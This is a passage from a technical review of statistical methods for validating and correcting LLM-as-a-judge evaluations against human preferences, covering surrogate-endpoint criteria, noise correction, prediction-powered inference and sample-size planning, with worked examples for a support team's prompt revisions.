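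Weir and Taylor describe a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which Burzykowski and Buyse introduced in 2006. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets one conclude the treatment also improves the outcome. The team calculates the range that should contain a new revision's human effect 95 percent of the time, then finds the judged effect at which the bottom of that range reaches zero. For these eight revisions the threshold is about 8.5 points, or a judged win rate of 58.5 percent, and only revision 8 exceeds it. With many more revisions and the same scatter, the threshold would fall to about 6.5 points.

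Researchers report this threshold far less often than R². Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*, found it in only 4 of 63 analyses of cancer trials. Several bodies have published cut-offs for R², but these differ, and *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls them arbitrary. One scheme that Cooper and colleagues used rates a trial-level R² of 0.7 as excellent if the surrogate also predicts well for individual patients. The scale in *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* rates 0.7 as only good. An R² of 0.7 is a correlation of about 0.84, which falls just short of the top category used by IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments. That category requires a correlation of at least 0.85 even at the lower end of its confidence interval.

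Surrogates that doctors use routinely often fail all of these standards. Cooper and colleagues report that the trial-level R² between tumour shrinkage and survival ranged from about zero to 0.84, with no clear pattern by cancer type. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* counted 47 studies that accepted the time until a cancer grows as a surrogate for survival, 15 of them without giving a quantitative argument.

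### A judge can pass within every change and fail across changes

Schultzberg applies this method to AI systems, with each change as one data point. He first proves that a judge can have within-change surrogacy without cross-change surrogacy, or the reverse.

To show that the first does not imply the second, he constructs a series of changes that each raise the judge's average score by one or two points. People like whatever raised the score in a random half of the changes and dislike it in the rest. Within any one change, people's reactions depend only on the score, so Prentice's central criterion holds exactly. Across changes, however, the human effect is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the judged effect. He uses the noisy judge described earlier to show that the second does not imply the first.

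Complete reversals are probably rarer with preference labels than in this construction, because the judge and the customers react to the same text. Milder reversals could still occur. For example, a judge might reward revisions that add detail, while customers welcome added delivery dates but resent added legal terms.

### How noise hides the relationship

A record of past changes contains estimates, and both the judged effect and the human effect would come out slightly differently with another sample of questions. This noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The R² calculated from the estimates tends towards

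$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2_{\text{true}}$$

where $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates (and have nothing to do with Cohen's kappa). A reliability is the share of the variance between changes that reflects real differences and not noise.

In Schultzberg's main example, true judged effects have a variance of 4 and each estimate adds noise with a variance of 1, so $\kappa_S$ is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. True effects on the outcome, which is whether customers' problems stay solved, have a variance of only 0.09. The noise variance is also 0.09, so $\kappa_Y$ is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24, which might lead a team to give up on a useful judge.

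The correction subtracts the average noise variance from each observed variance. In the example, the observed variances are 5 and 0.18, and the squared covariance between the two effects is 0.216. The uncorrected R² is 0.216 / (5 × 0.18), or 0.24. After subtraction, the variances are 4 and 0.09, and R² is 0.216 / (4 × 0.09), or 0.6. The covariance needs no correction if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

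The corrected R² is nearly right on average but still imprecise. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both estimates. On average, the uncorrected R² was too low by 0.37 and the corrected R² was too high by only 0.03, but the corrected R² from a single record was still typically off by about 0.17.

Human labels are the main source of noise for the support team. Suppose that, across revisions, the true effects have a standard deviation of three points for humans and four points for the judge, and that the judge compares 1,000 pairs per revision. With 100 human labels per revision, the human win rate has a standard error of five points, and the observed R² is about 0.14 when the true R² is 0.6. With 400 labels, the observed R² rises to about 0.31.

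The judge can also seem to predict people better than it does if the team shows both the same pairs, as is natural when collecting preference labels. If those pairs happen to favor the new prompt, both win rates will be too high together. Schultzberg's setting usually avoids this problem because he assumes that the judge scores one set of questions while the outcome comes from other customers, so the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. In his simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. For the judge described earlier that agreed with customers on 80 percent of 1,000 pairs, the correlation would be about 0.61.

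The team can avoid this by giving the judge and people different questions. Or it can keep the shared pairs, calculate the covariance of the errors from them, and subtract that as well. Daniels and Hughes's model includes a term for this covariance, though medical researchers rarely have the data to estimate it. Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, found the necessary correlation for only two of the 23 trials they combined.

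### When to adopt, reject or test a change

Schultzberg turns the corrected relationship into a rule that uses the judge's result to adopt a change, reject it, or send it to a test on real users. Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ be the average true effects on the judge's score and on the outcome, $\Omega_{SS}$ and $\Omega_{YY}$ their variances, $\Omega_{SY}$ their covariance, and $\sigma_S^2$ the noise variance of the new judged effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, then a change with judged effect $x$ has an outcome effect with mean and variance

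$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}\,(x-\mu_S), \qquad v = \Omega_{YY} - \frac{\Omega_{SY}^2}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}$$

The probability that the change has no benefit is $\Phi(-m(x)/\sqrt{v})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team chooses the highest probability it will accept and solves for the judged effect that produces it.

In the example, the average change raises the judge's score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. Each additional point of judged effect adds only about 0.09 points to the predicted outcome. At a judged effect of +2.94, the predicted gain is 0.28 points with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10 percent chance of no gain. A team that accepts a 10 percent risk of error therefore adopts changes at or above +2.94, rejects those at or below −3.02, and tests everything in between.

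Under this rule, the team adopts 14 percent of changes and rejects 6 percent without testing them, but still has to test the other 80 percent. The 10 percent risk applies to changes at the adoption threshold. Among all changes adopted this way, about 5 percent do no good. A stronger relationship between judged and human effects saves more tests. The adoption threshold falls to 1.85 points when R² is 0.9 and rises to 4.84 points when R² is 0.3, in which case fewer than 3 percent of changes reach it.

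This example predicts what users do, but the same calculation works for human preferences. Suppose the standard deviations are four and three points, as assumed above, R² is 0.6, and the average revision gains two points with the judge and half a point with people. At the same 10 percent risk, the support team would adopt revisions with a judged win rate of at least 56.3 percent and reject those at or below 45.7 percent. The revision with a judged win rate of 56 percent, which customers turned out to like slightly less than the old prompt, would have fallen just short of adoption, and the team would have let customers decide. With preference labels, the rule limits the risk that people dislike a revision but not the risk that it fails to help them.

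Preference labels also make it easier to build an unbiased record. Many teams run a user test only after a change passes a check by the judge, so their records leave out changes the judge scored badly. This can make the judge look better than it is, because the missing changes narrow the range of judged effects, and the correction can then subtract more variance than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1. A team that has saved its old answers, including those from revisions it never adopted, can collect preference labels on them now and rescore them all with its current judge.

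### Pooling unlike changes

Schultzberg shows that combining different kinds of past changes to get enough data, such as small prompt edits and switches to a new model, can create a correlation that is absent within each kind. Suppose that edits lower both the judge's score and the outcome by 3 on average, model switches raise both by 3, and within each kind the two effects vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The R² is zero within each kind but 0.81 when they are combined. The combined R² is high because the judge can distinguish switches from edits, but its scores wouldn't help a team choose between two edits.

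In a more realistic simulation, the R² was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for the two combined. Schultzberg took the rule fitted to both kinds together and applied it to the kind with the R² of 0.02, with a permitted risk of 5 percent. About a tenth of those changes were adopted, and 10.6 percent of the adopted changes had no benefit. A rule fitted to that kind alone would have required testing every change.

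Ren and colleagues had the same difficulty with Alzheimer's drugs that clear the protein amyloid-beta from the brain. The FDA had approved one of them, aducanumab, because it reduced amyloid. Across 23 trials of seven drugs, larger effects on amyloid went with larger effects on a standard dementia rating (slope 1.41, 95 percent interval 0.60 to 2.21). The relationship was much less certain for single drugs, with slopes of 5.57 for aducanumab (−0.82 to 11.82) and 2.09 for lecanemab (−1.48 to 5.54). Both intervals are consistent with a strong relationship or with none. The combined slope may describe what happens when any of the drugs removes more amyloid, or it may partly reflect other differences between the drugs.

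Schultzberg therefore sensibly advises teams to define their kinds of change before looking at the results, but this can't protect against kinds that nobody has noticed. When he drew one change in five from a hidden group with a weaker relationship, the corrected R² was nearly right (0.34 against a true 0.33). Yet 26 percent of the changes adopted under the rule did no good, although the permitted risk was 10 percent.

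### Clear headlines and clicks

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive. After excluding experiments with faulty randomization or too few readers, he had 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

He had measured both effects well, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was 0.023. The threshold for adoption was 134 points, more than the largest difference the scale allows, so the rule required testing every change. Splitting the changes into ten kinds did not help, since each kind had 9 to 27 changes and none showed a clear relationship.

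This is weak evidence against AI judges in general, because the judge and the readers were applying different criteria. A headline may attract clicks because it withholds the point of a story, but the instructions told the judge to mark such headlines down. The result does show that precise measurement can't make up for measuring the wrong thing, and that the rule fails safely when this happens. Behavior is hard to predict even when predicting it is the judge's task. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026), whose company sells such evaluations, measured a kappa of only 0.14 between a judge's choices and the winners of 330 tests of web pages.

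Persson and colleagues recovered much of a human effect from the same archive, which is compatible with Schultzberg's result. They asked their model to predict clicks, not to rate clarity. They also estimated the average effect of one kind of change, phrasing a headline as a question, while Schultzberg tested whether the judge could tell which changes would do better than others. Persson's average over all 417 experiments would be a single data point on Schultzberg's plot. Suppose question headlines lower the click rate by 0.1 points on average but raise it for some stories. A model that predicted a loss of 0.1 points for every story would get the average right but be no use for choosing between stories.

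### Tests against public votes

No comparable public record includes both judged and human effects for small revisions. The nearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where each data point is a different model and the outcome is people's votes.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, by Bora Kargi and David Salinas, compares eight AI judges with human votes on 55 models. In about 25,000 comparisons, each judge graded both answers on six qualities, such as factuality and clarity, with the answers shown in both orders. Agreement on single comparisons was poor, with a kappa between 0.15 and 0.23, but the judges' ratings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ratings. The errors in single verdicts largely averaged out over each model's roughly 900 comparisons.

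But the judges exaggerated the gaps between models. All eight tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low, and their average errors ranged from 28 to 63 Elo points. This can happen even when a judge doesn't favor any particular model. Suppose people prefer the stronger model's answers 64 percent of the time, which puts it 100 points ahead. A judge that usually picks the answer most people prefer might choose that model's answers 76 percent of the time, which puts it 200 points ahead. Medical trials that measure surrogates also tend to report larger benefits than trials that measure final outcomes, though probably for different reasons.

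Kargi and Salinas trace the exaggeration to counting every win the same, whether the judge scored the two answers 9 and 8 or 8 and 2. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 53 percent of the time if the judge's scores were close and 85 percent if they were far apart. The researchers therefore replaced each win with a probability fitted to human votes on other models. The average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, and the order of the models hardly changed. Even for the best judge, an interval still had to be at least 74 points wide, or 37 points on either side, to contain a new model's human rating 90 percent of the time. A lead of 37 points corresponds to a win rate of 55 percent.

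Han and Kim (2026) found much larger differences between judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study (they fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance). They had five judges compare answers from nine models in 4,000 Arena comparisons. They measured how well each judge's ranking matched the human ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For 23 pairs where people clearly preferred one model, they also counted how often each judge reached a clear conclusion and whether it agreed with people's.

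| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau | Clear conclusions that matched people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 and found 0.67. A tau of 0.89 means that the judge reversed 2 of the 36 pairs, and a tau of 0.17 means 15. The small Claude model matched the voters better than the two larger ones did. Han and Kim point out that this makes its preferences closer to the voters', not its verdicts more correct. Luna may have done poorly because it ran with its reasoning turned off.

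Teams without human labels often check one judge's conclusion with a second judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with Flash-Lite, Haiku and Luna. When two judges agreed, their shared conclusion matched people's 90 percent of the time on average, compared with 80 percent for a single judge. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna agreed with each of the other judges on only 8 of the 23 pairs, and the shared conclusion was right on 7 of those. Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed on all 23 and made the same single mistake, so checking one against the other didn't improve accuracy. Without human labels, a team can't tell whether a second judge is filtering out the first one's mistakes or repeating them.

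Collecting more verdicts from the same judge did not help either. With up to 100 verdicts per pair of models, Luna's verdicts did not converge on people's preference in 16 of the 23 pairs, Opus's in 8 and Sonnet's in 6. Flash-Lite and Haiku each needed only 25 verdicts to reach it on 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of them. A well-matched judge can thus be less noisy than individual voters, but more verdicts from a poorly matched judge mostly give a more certain estimate of that judge's own preference.

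The best published result is still the rank correlation of more than 0.98 that Arena reported for AutoEval in a test of more than 40 new models. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90 percent of the time when the gap between them was above 10 points, and 100 percent of the time when it was above 15. Below five points, even the human votes could not separate two models. These figures fit Arena's suggestion to use AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full human evaluation.

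Arena ran this test on its own product, under favorable conditions. Arena reports that voters' preferences shift over time, and the new models appeared within about three months of the last votes in the training data. AutoEval also automates only part of the rating. The reward model judges the new model's answers, but the ratings of the models it competes with are still based on human votes.

### Why the results differ

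The correlation is high largely because the systems' true ratings vary so widely. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 22 points, which is roughly what an average error of 18 points implies. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the correlation between judged and true ratings is about 0.98. For revisions of one prompt, whose true ratings might have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same errors reduce the correlation to about 0.41. The errors might be smaller for revisions, because answers from the same model share many of the features that a judge likes or dislikes. Nobody has shown that they are, and we can't tell from a correlation measured on 55 different models.

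The size of the gap between a judge's grades matters when using them to predict human preferences. In a small example from *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), people compared pairs of answers that a judge had also graded. The judge agreed with people on 11 of 22 pairs when its two grades were less than two points apart, which is no better than chance. It agreed on 9 of 10 pairs when the grades were two to four points apart, and on all 29 when the gap was larger.

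Han and Kim's five judges all compared the same nine models, so range can't explain why their rank correlations, on the measure that Kargi and Salinas used, ran from 0.22 to 0.97. The best judges did as well on nine models as Kargi and Salinas's did on 55, and the choice of judge separated good results from bad ones. Kargi and Salinas also cite another leaderboard, Arena-Hard, where a version of Gemini 2.5 won 79 percent of its comparisons and ranked second under one judge, but won 49 percent and ranked eighth under another.

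AutoEval also has the advantage of being trained on the votes it has to predict. Arena reports that its reward model predicts voters' choices 8 to 10 percent more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5 that are only prompted to judge. But the model has learned the preferences of Arena's visitors, and a bank's customers may have different ones. The support team therefore can't assume that AutoEval's 0.98 applies to its customers, although it could train a judge on their labels.

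### How many past changes a team needs

A team can learn little about a judge from a handful of past revisions. The table shows how uncertain an estimated cross-change R² of 0.6 would be if the team had measured every effect perfectly.

| Past changes | 95 percent interval for R² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.26 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.47 to 0.71 |

Noise in the human labels widens these intervals. Medical researchers often work with little data, and the analyses that Cooper and colleagues reviewed used from 4 to 191 studies. But those researchers were mostly describing a relationship, whereas a team that lets its judge decide which changes to adopt needs a reliable threshold.

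Schultzberg simulated this for a true R² of 0.6 and a permitted risk of 5 percent. On average the rule kept well within the limit, with about 3 percent of adopted changes doing no good. But 20 percent of teams with a record of 100 changes ended up with a rule that exceeded the permitted risk, compared with 13 percent of teams with 200 changes and 6 percent with 400. In the worst single case the risk was 17 percent. A team can protect itself by setting a stricter limit than it needs. The changes in the record must all be of the same kind as the next one. Once the judge is making decisions, only random audits can show whether the relationship between judged and human effects still holds.

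A team with several kinds of change and few examples of each can use information from each kind to help estimate the others. Ren and colleagues did this for Alzheimer's drugs, estimating a separate slope for each drug but assuming that the slopes resembled one another. The interval for lecanemab narrowed from (−1.48, 5.54) to (0.16, 3.17), and the interval for aducanumab also moved just above zero. The intervals for the other five drugs still included zero. The method gives clearer results partly because it assumes that the kinds are alike, which is often what the team is trying to find out.

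The support team would need 40,000 labels to collect 400 human labels on each of a hundred past revisions. With the same number, it could test 40 new revisions directly with its customers, at 1,000 labels each. A record of this size makes sense for a company that evaluates hundreds of similar changes a year, but the support team would do better to use its labels on the revision it is considering now.

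## Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A team that collects human labels on its current revision can still use the judge's verdicts. The judge compares both answers to every question, customers label a random sample of these pairs, and the team uses their labels to correct the win rate calculated from the judge's verdicts. The team doesn't need records of past revisions because it measures the judge's error on the change it is deciding about.

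### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the standard way to do this, which combines a few real measurements with many predictions from a model. For a win rate, let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the new answer in pair $i$ and 0 if it prefers the old one, and let $H_i$ be the same for the human verdict. The judge compares all $N$ pairs, and people label a random set $L$ of $n$ pairs. The corrected win rate is

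$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L}(H_i - J_i)$$

The first term is the judged win rate on all the pairs. The second is the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled pairs.

Suppose the support team's judge compares 10,000 pairs and prefers the new answer in 58 percent of them. Customers label 500 of these pairs. On that sample, the judge prefers the new answer 57 percent of the time and customers prefer it 51 percent of the time. The judge's rate is six points too high, so the corrected win rate is 58 + (51 − 57), or 52 percent.

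The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because it adds the judge's average once and subtracts it once. A broken judge that always picked the new answer would give 100 + (51 − 100), or 51 percent, which is the customers' verdict. This requires only that the team choose the labelled pairs at random from the judged ones. If customers label only the pairs with short answers, the second term measures the judge's error only on short answers.

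Without the correction, the team would report 58 percent with a margin of error of one point and conclude that customers clearly prefer the new prompt. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured how misleading such margins can be. They took six machine-translation datasets in which people had scored every translation, hid most of the human scores, and estimated the difference between pairs of systems. When they relied only on GEMBA, an automatic metric based on a language model, their 95 percent intervals contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than intervals based on the human scores alone.

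### How much the judge adds

The support team gains less from its judge. These are the 500 labelled pairs:

| | People prefer the new answer | People prefer the old answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the new answer | 208 | 77 | 285 |
| Judge prefers the old answer | 47 | 168 | 215 |
| Total | 255 | 245 | 500 |

The judge agrees with people on 376 of the 500 pairs, or 75.2 percent. On the other 24.8 percent, $H_i - J_i$ is either 1 or −1, and its average over all 500 pairs is −0.06. Its variance is therefore 0.248 − 0.06², or about 0.244, and the standard error of the correction is √(0.244/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The sampling error in the judge's 58 percent adds almost nothing to this. The 500 human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.51 × 0.49/500), which is also 2.2 points, so adding the 10,000 judged comparisons has not made the estimate more precise.

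When win rates are near 50 percent, the plain correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 75 percent of pairs. Many judges fall below that level. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68 percent of comparisons. With a judge like that, the plain correction would have a standard error about 12 percent larger than that of the human labels alone.

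The remedy is to give the judge less weight. The corrected win rate can also be written as

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_L + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_L)$$

where $\bar H_L$ and $\bar J_L$ are the human and judged win rates on the labelled pairs. A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the judged win rate is one point higher on all the pairs than on the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled pairs happened to be slightly unfavourable to the new prompt. The weight determines how much of that point to add to the customers' 51 percent.

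The best weight is the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's. Here that is (0.416 − 0.57 × 0.51) / (0.57 × 0.43), or 0.51, where 0.416 is the share of pairs on which both prefer the new answer. The estimate becomes 51.5 percent. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\text{Var}(H)}{n}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\rho^2\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and the judged verdicts. In this table $\rho$ is 0.51 and $\rho^2$ is 0.256, so the bracket is 1 − 0.95 × 0.256, or 0.757. The standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.9 points. Human labels alone would need 500/0.757, or about 660 pairs, to be as precise, so the judge is worth about 160 extra labels. If it compared an unlimited number of pairs, it would be worth about 170.

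The 95 percent interval now runs from about 48 to 55 percent, so the team still can't tell whether its customers prefer the new prompt. Relying on the judge alone would have hidden this uncertainty.

As Gao and colleagues point out, the share of human labels a judge saves is roughly $\rho^2$ when there are many more judged pairs than labelled ones. For win rates near 50 percent, the correlation is about twice the agreement minus one, which gives these savings:

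| Agreement with people | Human labels saved | Labels needed to match 500 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9% | 455 |
| 70% | 16% | 420 |
| 75% | 25% | 375 |
| 80% | 36% | 320 |
| 85% | 49% | 255 |
| 90% | 64% | 180 |

The human ceiling also limits the savings. If people disagree so much that the ceiling is 70 percent, even the best possible judge saves only 16 percent of the labels.

A team choosing between judges for this purpose should compare their values of $\rho^2$. Gao and colleagues ranked 25 to 35 automatic metrics per dataset by $\rho^2$, and the order differed substantially from a ranking based on how well each metric ranked whole systems. A metric that ranks systems well may therefore add little precision to a comparison of two. Even a metric that tends to disagree with people can reduce the number of human labels needed, because its best weight is then negative.

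They also recommend having both systems answer the same questions. Using different questions for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11 to 167 percent on average, depending on the dataset. With few labels, the usual interval can be too narrow, partly because they estimate the weight and the variance from the same small sample. For such cases, they offer a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a result chance would produce. The test assumes the differences are symmetric around their average, but it was more reliable than the ordinary test in their simulations.

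### The factor-of-two limit

A better formula would not rescue the support team. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the optimally weighted correction. However many verdicts the judge gives, it can multiply the value of each human label by at most

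$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

For the support team's judge that is 1.34.

Their main result covers judges that are no better than the system they evaluate, meaning that they match the true labels no more often than the system earns a good score. For such a judge, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so it can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose a system answers 90 percent of questions correctly and a judge grades 90 percent of those answers correctly. The judge errs as often as the system, so when it marks an answer wrong, the answer may well be right.

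High agreement does not guarantee any saving, since a judge with no skill can still agree with people often if they approve most answers.

Dorner and colleagues tested a judge that was worse than every system it ranked. They took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and simulated improved versions by correcting some of the mistakes. They then graded all the versions using GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 was 84 percent accurate on the exam, but it ranked the versions in the wrong order, with the most improved one below the original. If a system already answers correctly every question the judge gets right, it can improve only on questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks each of those improvements as a mistake.

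In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, adding an AI judge was rarely as useful as doubling the number of human labels, and often much less useful. The exception was a strong judge grading a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. They report that in earlier studies of prediction-powered evaluation, the gain was rarely equivalent to having 50 percent more labels and never to having 100 percent more. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem holds for any model.

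The theorem's condition does not hold for the support team, because its judge's agreement with people (75 percent) exceeds its new prompt's human win rate (near 50 percent). In principle, such a judge could cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, but only if it agreed with individual customers on more than 85 percent of pairs. The preference studies described earlier reached that level only by leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, or by comparing very unequal models. For preference labels, disagreement among people therefore usually limits the savings more than the theorem does.

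When developers evaluate frontier models, which may be better than any available judge, the limit matters most for tasks with correct answers. A stronger judge does not remove the need for human experts if the models it grades have improved just as much. Halving the experts' work is worthwhile, but it still leaves thousands of labels for experts to provide in a large evaluation.

A judge can save more than half of the human labels if it is more accurate than the system it grades. This can happen when answers are much easier to check than to produce, or when a developer has enough human labels to train a specialised judge. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also save somewhat more. The same mathematics applies to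 people who stand in for experts, so crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they grade can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists have long had a similar problem. If a medical test misses some infections and gives some false alarms, the share of people who test positive is not the share who are infected. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare with prediction-powered inference. If $\tilde p$ is the judged win rate, and $Se$ and $Sp$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the corrected win rate is

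$$\hat\theta = \frac{\tilde p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the support team's labelled sample, the judge prefers the new answer in 208 of the 255 pairs where people do, so its sensitivity is 0.816. It prefers the old answer in 168 of the other 245 pairs, so its specificity is 0.686. The corrected win rate is (0.58 + 0.686 − 1) / (0.816 + 0.686 − 1), or 53 percent. The table compares this with the other estimates from the same data.

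| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 58.0% | 0.5 |
| People alone, 500 pairs | 51.0% | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 52.0% | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 51.5% | 1.9 |
| Misclassification correction | 53.0% | 3.7 |

Misclassification correction is so imprecise here because it divides by $Se + Sp - 1$, which is only 0.50, doubling every error in the numerator. When a judge is close to guessing, the divisor is close to zero and the estimate is almost meaningless. Chen and colleagues prove that the plain prediction-powered estimate always has a smaller variance than misclassification correction in large samples.

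The older method's one advantage is that its labels can come from a sample with a different win rate. If the team measured its judge's error rates on last month's pairs, when people preferred the new answer only 30 percent of the time, it could still use those rates today, provided they have not changed. That is a strong condition, since a judge's error rates can differ between the old and the new system's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to include the error rates in the estimate, and lets them vary between groups of answers. But a team that can label a random sample of its current pairs has little reason to use misclassification correction.

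### Deciding how many labels to collect

Most teams choose the number of human labels by what they can afford. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the problem as a two-stage design, in which the judge grades everything first and people then grade a random subsample. The team starts with $n^*$, the number of labels it would need if it had no judge. With $N$ judged items, the number it needs is

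$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1-\rho^2}}$$

which follows from Kim's formula for the variance. In Kim's example, a study needs 200 human ratings and $\rho^2$ is 0.7. With 2,000 judged items, 65 human ratings are enough. More judging can never bring the number below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, or 60.

If the support team wants a standard error of two points, it needs 625 human labels without the judge. With 10,000 judged pairs and a $\rho^2$ of 0.256, it needs about 473 human labels. Judging a million pairs instead would save only about eight more human labels.

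The subsample can be uneven. If the judge predicts people well on delivery questions and badly on complaints, customers should label a larger share of the complaints, and the team then weights each label to correct for the unequal sampling. Kim works through a case with 500 items of each of two kinds, a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other, and a target equivalent to 200 labels. The smallest sample that meets the target has 94 labels, 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second. A uniform sample would need about 101, so the reduction is small. Across the cases Kim examined, the reduction reached 12.9 percent when the judge was very good on one kind and very poor on the other.

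All these calculations need an estimate of $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the team will collect too few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides free software for similar planning. The team could also label in two batches and use the first to decide the size of the second.

### Modelling where the judge and people differ

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without explaining its mistakes. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, try to explain them with a model called Bridge. It assumes that every answer, or pair of answers, has an unobserved human preference score, $Z^h$, and that the judge's score is a distorted version of it:

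$$Z^{l} = \beta Z^{h} + \gamma^\top X$$

Here $X$ contains features such as length, formatting and sentiment. Each entry of $\gamma$ measures how much a feature shifts the judge's score beyond its effect on people's scores.

Nobody observes $Z^h$, so the researchers start from the probability that the judge gives each possible verdict. They obtain these probabilities either directly from the model or by asking it many times, and convert them into $Z^l$. An ordinary regression of the human labels on $Z^l$ and $X$ then yields $\beta$ and $\gamma$, with a confidence interval for each feature. Across six judges and two collections of answers, one of them from Chatbot Arena, the adjusted verdicts matched human verdicts better than the raw ones did.

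Human labels are essential here because people may value the same feature that the judge rewards. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested what happens when researchers remove the effect of length without checking whether people also prefer longer answers. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people did give longer summaries higher scores. After the judge's preference for length was removed, it found 43 percent of the best summaries, down from 52 percent. Bridge avoids this mistake as long as its human labels are good, because it estimates how length affects the judge relative to how it affects people.

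The model may still be wrong, for example because the team left an important feature out of $X$. A careful team would therefore use Bridge's predictions instead of the raw verdicts in the prediction-powered formula. The labelled sample corrects the predictions' average error, and the estimate is more precise when the predictions are good.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another approach is to let the judge decide only the cases where it is likely to be right. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) uses a small set of human labels to choose a confidence threshold, so that the judge agrees with the human majority at a stated rate on the cases it decides. To measure confidence, the method shows the judge examples of several people's past choices, has it imitate each person in turn, and checks how much the imitations agree. If a cheap judge is not confident enough, the case goes to a more expensive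 one. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

On a set of summaries, the judges decided 78 percent of cases when the target was 80 percent agreement, 56 percent when it was 90 percent, and 29 percent when it was 95 percent. The method met the 90 percent target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4-turbo decided every case, it never met that target. Newer judges might decide more cases, but people would still disagree on the close ones.

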